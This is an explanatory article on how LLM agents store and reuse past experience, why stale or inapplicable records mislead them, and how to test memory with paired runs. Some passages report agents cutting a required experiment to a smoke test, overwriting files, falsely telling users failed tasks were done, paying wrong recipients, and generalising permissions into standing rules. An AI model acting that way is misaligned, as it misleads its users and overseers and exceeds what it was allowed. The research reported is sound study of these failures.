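# Reusing past experience in LLM agents when the situation has changed: stale advice and how to check that it applies

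## How an agent stores experience and puts it back into its prompt

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by taking actions, such as clicking a link or running a command, and reading the results. The model's weights normally stay fixed between tasks, so by default the agent starts each task with no record of earlier ones. Many developers therefore add an external memory. The agent saves some text from each finished task and copies it into the prompt when a new task resembles the old one. Research on agent memory has grown quickly, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers on it from 2023 to 2025.

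The weakness is easy to state. Saved text describes what worked in an earlier situation, and the situation may have changed since.

### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. It observes something, the model chooses an action, the program carries the action out, and the result becomes the next observation. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write one turn of this loop as

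$$L(q, M, o_i) \rightarrow a_i, \qquad T(s_i, a_i) \rightarrow s_{i+1}$$

Here $L$ is the language model, $q$ the user's instruction, $M$ a memory made of text, $o_i$ the current observation and $a_i$ the chosen action. The function $T$ represents the environment, taking the current state $s_i$ and the action and producing the next state. The loop ends when the model outputs a stop action or the agent reaches a step limit.

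The prompt contains an instruction, an observation and a memory. The instruction stays the same throughout. The observation changes at every step. A web agent's observation is a text outline of the page, and a coding agent's is mostly code and command output. The memory starts out as documentation for built-in actions like CLICK and TYPE. The agent adds recalled experience to it, usually in the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads first). The model that reads the prompt and picks the next action is called the executor.

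The executor gets the observation $o_i$ but never $s_i$. If the observation leaves out a fact about the world, the executor has to look it up, assume it, or take it from $M$.

### Five forms of experience record

An experience record is anything an agent stores from an earlier task for later reuse. The rawest form is the full trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from one attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent opened some drawers, went to desk 1, where both the mug and the lamp were, and picked up the mug. It then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on the lamp, but failed because there was no lamp there.

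Reflexion, published in March 2023, added written reflection. After a failure, the model reads its own trajectory and writes a note on what went wrong. In this case the note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the next attempt should start there. The next attempt succeeded in three actions. With up to three such notes in the prompt, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials. But the program resets the room between trials, so the lamp is certain to be on desk 1 again. The same note would not help in a room where the lamp is on a shelf.

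General lessons are meant to apply to a wider range of tasks. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) has a model compare failed and successful attempts and maintain a list of rules, which it can add to, edit, and vote up or down. A rule starts with a score of two and is removed when its score reaches zero. One of the resulting rules was that an agent searching for an item should "consider its nature and its typical usage". With that rule in its prompt, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners first, instead of going through drawers and cabinets as it had before. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives each lesson a fixed layout, with a title, a one-sentence description, and a few sentences of content. Both methods tell the model to keep details of the original task out of the lesson.

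A workflow is between a trajectory and a lesson: it keeps the steps but replaces the details with variables. Agent Workflow Memory introduced this form in September 2024. From a task like buying dry cat food on Amazon, it extracts the routine "search for a product on Amazon" and replaces "dry cat food" with "{product-name}". Each step contains a short description of the page, the reasoning, and the action.

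Finally, an agent can store experience as skills, which it calls like functions. An early example is Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that kept a library of programs it had checked by running them. Wang and colleagues also tried turning their workflows into functions. Their `login(username, password)` fills in both boxes and clicks submit as one action. This is efficient unless the page responds unexpectedly. For example, when a user types "New York" into a flight-booking site, the site often shows a list of nearby airports, and a fixed booking function has to choose from that list without having seen it.

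Ouyang and colleagues compared three forms of stored experience, using the same retrieval method for each, on the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks with no memory, 40.6% with trajectories, 44.4% with workflows and 49.7% with lessons. This ranking does not always hold. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, across all the sites, the agent succeeded on 40.8% of tasks with workflows and 41.7% with no memory.

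A more general record can help with more tasks, but it preserves less of the circumstances in which it was true. For example, the mug trajectory still contains the line in which the lamp appears on desk 1, which a lesson about looking for lamps on desks would leave out.

### From a new task to a filled prompt

Retrieval means selecting stored records for the current task. Ouyang and colleagues use a deliberately simple version, and most other versions differ from it only in details.

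1. Encode the task. An embedding model turns the text of the new task into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The memory already holds a vector for each earlier task.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the new vector and every stored one.
3. Sort the stored tasks by similarity and take the top $k$. The default here is $k = 1$.
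4. Paste the records from those tasks into the system prompt.

Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, give the formula for the second step:

$$\text{sim}(q, P_i) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(P_i)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(P_i) \rVert}$$

where $q$ is the new task, $P_i$ is the task behind stored record $i$, and $E$ is the embedding. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and around 0 when the texts have little in common.

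Prompts vary widely in how strictly they require the agent to use the pasted text. Ouyang and colleagues tell the executor "You can use it when you feel it's relevant", and ask it to discuss each item before acting. When Zhao and colleagues moved lessons from one set of tasks to another, they told the agent that following the lessons closely was "MANDATORY".

Choosing past experiences by similarity works fairly well. In the ALFWorld tests of Zhao and colleagues, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with examples from the most similar past tasks and 42.5% with examples from random past successes. A baseline agent with no learned experience succeeded 40% of the time. The whole ReasoningBank procedure, including writing new records, added only about 4% to the tokens used per task. But on the shopping tasks, recalling more experiences lowered the success rate, from 49.7% with one to 44.4% with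 four. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra ones introduced conflicts or noise.

The second step compares only the text of one task with the text of another. It doesn't account for which programs are running, which version of the site is live, or what the last person to use the machine did, unless somebody wrote that into the task. Two requests with identical wording get a similarity of 1 even if everything else about their situations is different. Taking the top $k$ also always returns $k$ records, however poor the best match is, unless the designer adds a minimum score.

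### Case-based reasoning and the step that goes missing

The idea of solving a problem by digging up an old one is much older than LLMs. Researchers in the 1980s called it case-based reasoning, and Hatalis and colleagues credit its standard four-step cycle to a 1994 paper by Aamodt and Plaza:

1. Retrieve cases similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse the knowledge in them to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal to fit the constraints of the new problem.
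4. Retain the new problem and its solution as another case.

The method assumes that similar problems tend to have similar solutions. The third step is there for when they don't.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, turn the cycle into a formula for an LLM agent, a policy that first picks a case and then picks an action:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

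Memento stores past cases in a bank $M$. Each case consists of a state, an action and a reward. In the current state $s$, the agent retrieves case $c$ with probability $\mu(c \mid s, M)$. The language model, shown the state and that case, then takes action $a$ with probability $p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$. The overall probability of action $a$ is the product of these two probabilities, summed over all cases. The language model stays fixed, so the agent can improve only through its cases and $\mu$. The simple version of Memento retrieves cases by cosine similarity. Another version trains a small network to estimate how likely each case is to be a good reference for the current task.

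The probabilities $\mu$ sum to one over the bank, so the agent always retrieves some case and has no option to use none. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues assign both the "reuse" and "revise" steps of the cycle to a single factor, $p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$, so any revising has to happen inside the same model call that chooses the action.

The plain retrieve-and-insert pipeline has the same gap, since it retrieves, reuses and retains experience but has no explicit step for revising it. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that in Voyager, ExpeL, Reflexion and Agent Workflow Memory, the recalled item is only an input to a model that still decides each step. A capable model may therefore notice that the old advice doesn't fit. But the pipeline doesn't require this check, a developer has no separate revision to inspect, and executors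 often just copy what they recall. Zhao and colleagues list such imitation as an advantage of retrieving similar tasks, saying that the agent "only needs to closely imitate the successful trajectory". They worked only with deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, which makes imitation much safer.

### Relevant, applicable and stale

In an invented example, an agent tries to deploy a new version of a web service in March, and the deployment fails with the error "port 8080 is already in use." (A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens for network traffic, and normally only one program can listen on it at a time.) The agent finds a leftover test server using the port, kills that process, and deploys successfully. It stores the lesson "If deployment fails because port 8080 is in use, kill the process on that port and retry."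 In June the same error appears on the same machine, but the process now using the port handles live payments.

The advice depends on a precondition, which is a fact that must be true for an action to be possible and to have its intended effect. The March fix requires that some process holds the port and that nobody needs that process. In June, a process still holds the port, but someone needs it, and the lesson includes only the first precondition. The concept comes from classical AI planning, where formal languages such as STRIPS make the preconditions and effects of every action explicit (Jiang, Li and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Records in current agent memories often leave them out, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026).

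Preconditions help distinguish whether a record is relevant, applicable or stale. A record is relevant if it is similar in subject to the current task, which is all that retrieval by similarity measures. It is applicable if its preconditions hold in the current situation. It is stale if it was correct when the agent stored it but is no longer correct because the world has changed. In June, the March lesson about port 8080 is still relevant because the error message is the same, but it is inapplicable because it is stale. A record can also be inapplicable without being stale. If the agent had recalled the lesson before the change, while working on a second machine where port 8080 had always carried payments, the lesson would still have been correct for the first machine but wrong for the second.

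The difference between then and now can be of four kinds:

- Another starting state. The task and the rules are the same, but things begin in different places, like the desk lamp in a room where it isn't on desk 1.
- Another action format or tool interface. The plan is still good, but the stored commands no longer match the tool. A login skill that refers to a text box by its identifier breaks when a redesign renames the box.
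- A changed environment. The action still runs and now has a different result. Port 8080 belongs here, and it is a nasty case because the command will succeed: the process will die, the deployment will go through, and the payments will stop.
- A changed request. The user wants something that sounds similar and isn't. Wang and colleagues mention a mismatch of this sort, with stored examples about buying things on Amazon and new tasks about applying for jobs there.

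These can overlap, of course, and a redesigned website may well bring several at once.

We can apply Memento's formula to the port example with made-up numbers. Suppose the bank holds two cases, the March fix and an unrelated note about a full disk. Retrieval picks the March fix with probability 0.9 and the disk note with probability 0.1. The model kills the process 80% of the time when shown the March fix and 10% of the time when shown the disk note. The overall probability of killing the process is then $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. If the state $s$ contains only the request and the error message, this probability is the same whether a forgotten test server or the payment system is listening on the port, because neither the retrieval probabilities nor the model's action probabilities depend on which one it is.

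## Why an agent follows advice that no longer fits

The port calculation assumed that the model kills the process 80% of the time once it has read the March fix. That figure is invented, but agents do tend to repeat what they recall. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely three agents do this and how it affects their accuracy when the recalled answers are wrong.

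### Similar tasks, similar answers

EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. AgentDriver plans the next few seconds of a car's path. The CIC-IoT agent uses the features of network traffic to pick the type of attack from a list of 34. Each of the three agents stores pairs of a task and its own answer. On a new task, it gives the model the most similar pairs as worked examples: four for health records, one for driving and three for network traffic. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

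Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding records along the way:

- Fixed memory: add nothing.
- Store everything.
- Noisy selection: add an answer if a language model judges it to be good.
- Accurate selection: add an answer only if it agrees with the known correct one. This stands in for a careful human reviewer.

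The health-records agent answered 13.0% of questions correctly when it stored everything, 16.9% with a fixed memory and 38.9% with accurate selection. So growing the memory from 100 records to 2,411 without a filter was worse than keeping it fixed. The driving agent's success rates followed the same order, at 32.5%, 40.5% and 50.9%. The differences were small on intrusion detection.

Xiong and colleagues explain this by what they call experience following, in which an agent's answer closely resembles a recalled answer when the new task closely resembles the recalled one. For each task, they measured input similarity, between the new task and the recalled task, and output similarity, between the two answers. For the health-records agent, they used the cosine similarity of the questions to measure input similarity and a program that detects plagiarism in code to measure output similarity. Output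 similarity rose with input similarity for all three agents. Two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, showed the same pattern on the driving task.

This correlation doesn't prove copying, because similar questions often have similar correct answers, and an agent that ignored its memory would show some correlation too. Two other experiments on the driving agent are better evidence. In one, the program retrieved the same examples as before but replaced the agent's own earlier path with the correct one. A gap in success rate opened immediately between the two versions. In the other, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in the starting memory and let the agent add nothing afterwards. Performance dropped within 500 tasks. In both experiments only the recalled answers changed, so they must have caused the difference.

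With unfiltered or noisy storage, the gap in the first experiment widened over time because the agent copies a wrong path, stores its copy, and retrieves that copy for a later task. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. With accurate selection, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than with the correct paths.

### Correct records that make bad examples

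Filtering out wrong answers doesn't solve the whole problem, as the experiments on deletion showed. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that agents rarely retrieve, which saved a lot of space and changed accuracy little. They also tried deleting records by usefulness. Under that rule, the agent deletes record $i$ if

$$n_i \ge n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i} \Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta$$

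Here $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, $q_m$ is the $m$-th later task that used it, $e_m$ is the agent's answer to that task, and $\Phi$ is an evaluator's score for the answer. The designer sets the minimum count $n$ and the threshold $\beta$. For the health-records agent with an accurate evaluator, $n$ was 5 and $\beta$ was 0.7, so a record was removed once the agent had used it in at least five tasks and answered no more than 70% of them correctly.

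The same evaluator decided what to add and what to delete. The figures below are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Noisy evaluator, no deletion | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Noisy evaluator, deletion by usefulness | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Accurate evaluator, no deletion | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
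| Accurate evaluator, deletion by usefulness | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

With an accurate evaluator, deletion helped all three agents, raising the health-records agent from 38.9% to 42.7%. With a noisy evaluator, deletion lowered the intrusion agent from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below what it achieved with its original 100 records. The intrusion agent's noisy evaluator was a language model that received the same traffic features as the agent and had to judge whether the agent's answer was right. It had little information that the agent lacked, so it could easily mark good records as bad.

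The gain from deleting records is harder to explain with the accurate evaluator, because every record the agent had added was already known to have the right answer. For each task, Xiong and colleagues found the recalled record whose answer was closest to the agent's new answer. They then split the tasks into two groups by whether the agent later deleted that record. Input similarity was about the same in both groups, but output similarity was much lower where the record was later deleted. The deleted records thus resembled the new tasks in their questions but not in their answers, which they call misaligned experience replay.

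Suppose a stored question asks how many patients received a certain drug, and a new question asks how many times the hospital gave it. The wording is nearly the same and both programs read the same table, but the stored program correctly counts patients for its own question, while the new one has to count doses.

It is less clear how much harm such records do. In 2025 Xiong and colleagues took the low output similarity to mean that the agent got little from the record and fell back on its own reasoning. In the ACL version of the paper, which has the same title, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further, writing that some seemingly correct answers have "limited or even misleading value" as examples. The similarity measurement can't separate limited value from misleading value. An agent that faithfully copied a misaligned record would produce an answer that was similar to the record's but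 wrong. The deletion rule can't distinguish a bad record from one that happens to come up on hard tasks, because it never runs the same task without the record.

The conference version also has somewhat different numbers. According to *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a slide deck for a Japanese reading group (Ida, 2026), the health-records agent's scores are nearly unchanged at 13.1%, 16.8% and 38.5%, but the intrusion agent's changed more, to 59.9%, 71.5% and 85.4%. A fourth agent, which predicts the output of a hidden linear function, fits the pattern for adding records. It scored 55.5% when it stored everything, 67.5% with a fixed memory and 71.0% with accurate selection. Deleting records by usefulness lowered the last score slightly, to 69.8%.

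None of these agents worked in a world that changed. Xiong and colleagues tested what they call a task distribution shift by sorting the same tasks into three clusters and presenting one cluster after another. The right answer to each task stayed the same, so their records could be wrong or inapplicable but not stale. A stale record would be harder to catch than most of their bad records, because its answer was right when the agent stored it and would have passed even the accurate check. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that even corrected trajectories can cause errors after minor shifts in context.

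### How a recalled record misleads

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on six benchmarks, and on each one the agent could recall records only from the others. This helped on average. With GPT-5-mini and general lessons as records, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. But the agent solved some tasks without memory and failed them with it. Kim and colleagues sorted these cases of negative transfer into three categories, but they don't report how common each one is.

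One category is domain-mismatched anchoring, in which a record resembles the new task on the surface but differs in structure, and the agent builds on the record's assumptions. In one case that fits this description, the agent recalled a full trajectory about predicting house prices. One command in it passed an argument named `sparse` to a data-encoding function, and the next line showed the function rejecting that argument with an error. Despite this warning, the agent decided to use the trajectory as a reference for its first steps, ran commands that didn't suit the new task, and failed with an error. Another agent received a lesson drawn from the same benchmark, which advised it to inspect the evaluation requirements and adapt to changes in library interfaces, and it solved its task.

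A remembered check can also create false confidence. The agent runs the check, sees it pass, and stops looking at what the task requires. One task was to improve a program that navigates mazes and to deliver five trained copies of it. The agent recalled a sensible lesson, which was to make sure that the data files and pretrained models exist before starting an expensive experiment. It then cited this lesson as a reason to skip the long run and do only "a short smoke test", meaning a quick run to see whether the program works at all.

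The third category is a good practice applied where it doesn't belong. In a C++ exercise, the agent had to convert an age in seconds into years on each planet. It recalled a workflow from an R task, where the solution was to write everything into one new file with a single shell command. That works reliably for creating a file, but the C++ project already had a header file and a source file, and the agent overwrote them without checking their structure.

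An agent can also make the mistake of predicting that an action will succeed because similar actions did. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system in which a language model predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. To make the prediction, the model is given five past transitions with similar actions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the observation that followed.

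In an ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart, and the proposed action was "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". In the closest match in memory, the agent had successfully taken soap bottle 1 from a shelf. Another recalled transition showed soap bottle 2 on the garbage can. The model predicted that the agent would pick the bottle up, but the result was "Nothing happens." Zhang and colleagues don't say which condition failed. One plausible explanation is that the agent was already holding the first bottle, and ALFWorld lets an agent carry only one object at a time.

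The other case comes from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The model predicted that a command to connect a light bulb to a switch "using yellow wire" would succeed, but the simulator didn't recognize the command. Of the five recalled transitions, two were successful connections, neither with a "using" phrase. The other three were commands rejected because they didn't name the exact terminals. The new command did name them, but failed for a different reason.

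Recalled experience can also worsen an agent's results even when it is correct. *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares agents that refine one solution step by step with agents that search a tree of alternatives. Memory helped the step-by-step agents avoid repeating mistakes, but it reduced the variety of solutions that the tree-search agents tried, which could leave them with a worse final solution.

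### Why similarity scores miss the deciding fact

In all these cases, retrieval worked as intended and returned a record on the right subject. But an action can depend on a very small part of the situation, while a similarity score is computed from all of the text.

WorldEvolver's score makes this easy to see, because it only counts words. It uses the Jaccard score, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either:

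$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1" and "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1" share four of their seven distinct words, so they score about 0.57. The score would be the same whether the agent's hand was empty or full. A record of the identical command, carried out successfully with an empty hand, would score 1 even if the agent's hand were now full.

Sometimes the deciding fact is in the text but is only one word long. If two texts each have $n$ distinct words and differ in one of them, their Jaccard score is $(n-1)/(n+1)$. This is 0.67 for texts of 5 words and 0.96 for texts of 50, so the deciding word counts for less as the description gets longer. ScienceWorld, for example, has tasks about boiling a substance and tasks about freezing one, and a boiling record retrieved for a freezing task could send the agent to the stove instead of the freezer.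 Embeddings can do better, but comparing them still gives no special weight to the word the action depends on.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that adding more of the current state to the query, to retrieve advice that fits better, can make retrieval less accurate. They compared their system, WorldEvolver, which matches on the action alone, with a baseline that matches on the full text of state and action. On ALFWorld, the top match was right 78.3% of the time for the action alone and 52.9% for the full text. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 68.7% and 65.3%. They attribute the difference to the long, repetitive state descriptions in these environments, which drown out the action. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the baseline used embeddings and WorldEvolver used word overlap.

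In other cases the deciding fact isn't in the query, as with the process behind port 8080. Using a better model to read the same text doesn't help much then. Kim and colleagues had a language model choose the three most helpful records from the 20 most similar ones. Across three benchmarks, the agent solved 59.8% of tasks with these records, compared with 63.0% when it used the three most similar records and 58.4% with no memory. They suspect that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need.

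Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested the extreme case, in which a model has only outdated information. The model had to choose among three options, such as three airlines, and its prompt contained an old note about the user's preference that was no longer correct. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, followed the note 92% to 100% of the time. They had little basis for choosing differently, because the prompt gave no sign that the note was out of date and the test didn't let them decline to answer.

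### Whether newer models copy less

Most of the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied ran on a model from 2024. None of the later studies repeats their similarity measurement on a 2026 model, so the evidence about newer models is indirect. It suggests that stronger models are better at ignoring plainly outdated advice but still follow advice that seems current.

In a second set of tests, Hu and Ramachandran compared four sizes of Qwen3 model on prompts that contained both an outdated note and the correct value, in a dated entry labeled as current. The smallest model followed a plain outdated note 19% of the time, and the three larger ones almost never did. They then made the note more convincing in several steps, for example by giving it a later date. At the most convincing level, the models followed it 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of the time, from smallest to largest.

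The date had the strongest effect on the two larger models, and dating the note just one day after the current entry was enough to cause it. These models read the dates correctly, and trusting the newer of two entries is usually sensible. But a memory system could mislead them by stamping an old record with the date of its last edit. Even the largest of these models is small by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems.

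Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied a 2026 model directly. They used DeepSeek-V4-flash, released in April, with five memory methods, and collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A second model, GPT-5.6, compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for the cause. It traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a record that the agent had followed:

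- In 70 cases the record itself was wrong.
- In 41 cases the record was valid but didn't apply to the task.
- In 45 cases the agent misused a valid record.
- In 28 cases the agent followed one record while the memory held a better one.

In one case, the agent's memory held a rule that an ALFWorld lamp task is finished once the object is next to the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed, even though the trajectory it was drawn from contradicted it. The causes of failure varied with the form of the records. With ExpeL's rules, 31 of 101 failures came from wrong records and 5 from records that didn't apply. With workflows, 2 of 68 failures came from wrong records and 11 from records that didn't apply.

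These counts may miss some cases, because GPT-5.6 judged mostly from the agent's written reasoning, and an agent can copy a record without mentioning it. Chance also causes some failures. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. With existing memory methods, it failed about as many of these tasks or more. DeepSeek-V4-flash clearly follows bad records, but the number of extra failures is not large compared with its normal variation between runs.

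Results for other recent models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the predictions that WorldEvolver made from past transitions, without filtering out the uncertain ones. Success rates fell in three of four settings, for example from 49.3% to 43.3% on ALFWorld, though the differences are within statistical noise. A memory system that helps one model may also do nothing for another. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three models across several memory systems. Mem0 helped GPT-5.5 the most and Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less, and no system reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash.

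Models also differ in how broadly they write their notes. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote notes after harmless sessions and saw them again in later tasks. GPT-5.6 turned a permission into a standing rule in 15% of its notes about permissions, while the Claude models in the study did so in 69% to 94% of theirs. A narrow note leaves less room for misuse, but notes about what had taken priority in an earlier session still led GPT-5.6 to take more unsafe actions in later ones.

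## Testing whether recalled experience helps or harms

The effect of a memory depends on the model, the records and the tasks, so good results with one agent are weak evidence that memory will help another. The direct test is to run the same agent with and without its memory.

### The paired test

1. Fill the memory from one set of tasks, then freeze it. During the test the agent reads records but writes none.
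2. Run the executor on every test task without memory.
3. Run it on the same tasks with memory, keeping the model, tools, step limit and starting state the same. Use one retrieval method and one value of $k$ throughout, and save the recalled text.
4. Score each run by checking the resulting state of the world.
5. Sort the tasks into those solved both times, those solved neither time, those solved only with memory (rescued) and those solved only without it (broken).

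If the store isn't frozen, each task changes what the agent can recall for the next one, and the result depends on the order of the tasks. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) fills the memory on 100 tasks, freezes it, and then tests the agent on 50 new tasks of the same kind. The agent solved 39 of the 50 without memory and 47 to 49 with it. The saved text can be used later to compare two executors or two prompts. Both can receive the same recalled records, so a difference in retrieval can't explain a difference in the results.

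Tasks that an agent solves without memory but fails with it are worth counting separately, because the average success rate doesn't show them. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without memory. With memory, it solves 12 that it had failed and fails 4 that it had solved, for a total of 68. The success rate rises by 8 points, but the 4 new failures are the first place to look for bad advice. Kim and colleagues found their cases of negative transfer by looking at this group.

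Is the gain real? McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is the usual tool for paired results like these. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, gives a clear recipe for the exact version. It ignores the 84 tasks whose result stayed the same. If memory made no difference, each of the other 16 would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The two-sided $p$-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4:

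$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{16}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{2 \times 2517}{65536} \approx 0.077$$

A fair coin would give a result at least this extreme about once in 13 tries, so the result is not significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The net gain alone doesn't determine $p$. Rescuing eight tasks and breaking none also gains 8 points, with $p \approx 0.008$, while rescuing 30 and breaking 22 gives the same gain with $p \approx 0.33$.

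A common approximation to the test, without a correction for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.046 for the 12-to-4 split, making a doubtful result look significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact form when fewer than 25 pairs disagree and adds a confidence interval for the difference. Testing on more tasks also helps. If memory really rescues 12% of tasks and breaks 4%, a tester needs roughly 200 tasks for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

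Running each of 100 tasks five times doesn't produce 500 independent pairs, because the five pairs from each task share whatever makes that task easy or hard. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) notes this problem in its own McNemar tests, so it also counts how many tasks gained and how many lost.

### Changes that memory did not cause

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was used. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choices.

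In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) found that nearly all the tasks memory seemed to rescue or break reflected random variation between runs. They ran a coding agent on the same 500 repairs, four times without memory and four times with each of four memory configurations. Depending on the configuration, a run with memory solved an average of 17.3 to 20.4 tasks that a run without memory failed, and failed 15.3 to 21.4 that the run without memory solved. But when two runs without memory were compared, each also solved an average of 18.1 tasks that the other failed.

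They then had a language model read the runs and look for recalled entries that the agent had acted on. In 87 runs with memory, the agent failed a task that it had solved all four times without memory. In 80 of these it hadn't acted on any recalled entry, and only one of the 87 contained a harmful use of memory. So a tester should run the no-memory condition at least twice, to learn how many tasks change outcome between identical runs, and should read the runs that failed only with memory before attributing the failure to a recalled entry. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) likewise counts a use as harmful only if acting on the entry made the outcome worse.

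Recalled text also makes the prompt longer, which may itself do harm. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore compares biased memories with both neutral memories and no memories. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses shuffled records as a kind of placebo. Shuffled records are a useful addition to a no-memory run but a poor substitute for it, because matched records can score better than shuffled ones only because the shuffled ones hurt performance. Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing from the matched records compared with having no memory.

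### Why the original conditions flatter memory

Most tests of memory give the agent new tasks in the same, unchanged environment where it gathered its records. Nearly every relevant record still applies there, so these tests measure how much memory helps when its advice is right.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had valid experience, out-of-date experience or none. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Six models did one task and then a second of the same kind, either on the same version or, without being told, on the other. When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience.

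A test under the original conditions would show that memory raises the success rate by 37 points, but after the change memory lowers it by 40. Memory therefore still raises the average success rate if fewer than about 48% of tasks come after a change. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but a failure does much less damage when the agent knows it has failed. When the documentation was complete, the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience. The fourth step of the paired test therefore checks the state of the world and ignores the agent's final message.

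The records should also come from the agent itself, because an example carefully written by a person can hide most of the harm from outdated experience. In one comparison, agents given their own outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time. Agents given a history written by the researchers, in which the earlier agent checked its result, succeeded 88% of the time because they copied the check along with the outdated call.

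Changing the environment may make a task harder for everyone, so the no-memory agent has to face the change too. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, ran 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. An agent met each task six times. In half of the experiment nothing changed, and in the other half they silently altered the data after the third time. On the 700 tasks in their main comparison, these were the success rates over the last three attempts:

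| | Unchanged | Changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory with plain retrieval | 83.4% | 18.4% | −65.0 |
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | −3.5 |

The simplest estimate of the harm due to memory is the difference between the two drops:

$$\Delta = (S_{\text{mem}}^{\text{changed}} - S_{\text{mem}}^{\text{unchanged}}) - (S_{\text{none}}^{\text{changed}} - S_{\text{none}}^{\text{unchanged}})$$

Here $S$ is a success rate, and $\Delta$ is −61.5 points. Ren and Zhang's own version also compares each agent with its own performance before the change, and gives −64.8 points for retrieval and −2.8 for no memory.

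Memory can raise an agent's success rate while also causing more harmful mistakes. On 283 tasks that required an action, such as paying someone back, the agent with memory succeeded 43.3% of the time after the change, against 37.1% without memory. But it acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts, for example by sending money to whoever used to have that phone number, while the agent without memory did so once. For agents that act, a tester needs to count wrong actions separately from failures.

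### A warehouse with a blocked aisle

*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of memory under several kinds of change. Its benchmark has 100 navigation cases in a simulated warehouse of about 16 by 30 metres. The agent has to find one item, visit several in order, or find something and come back. At each step it gets its position and a camera image, but no map. If it moves into an obstacle, it stays in place and uses one of its 200 steps. The model, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, had fixed weights and ran with its reasoning switched off.

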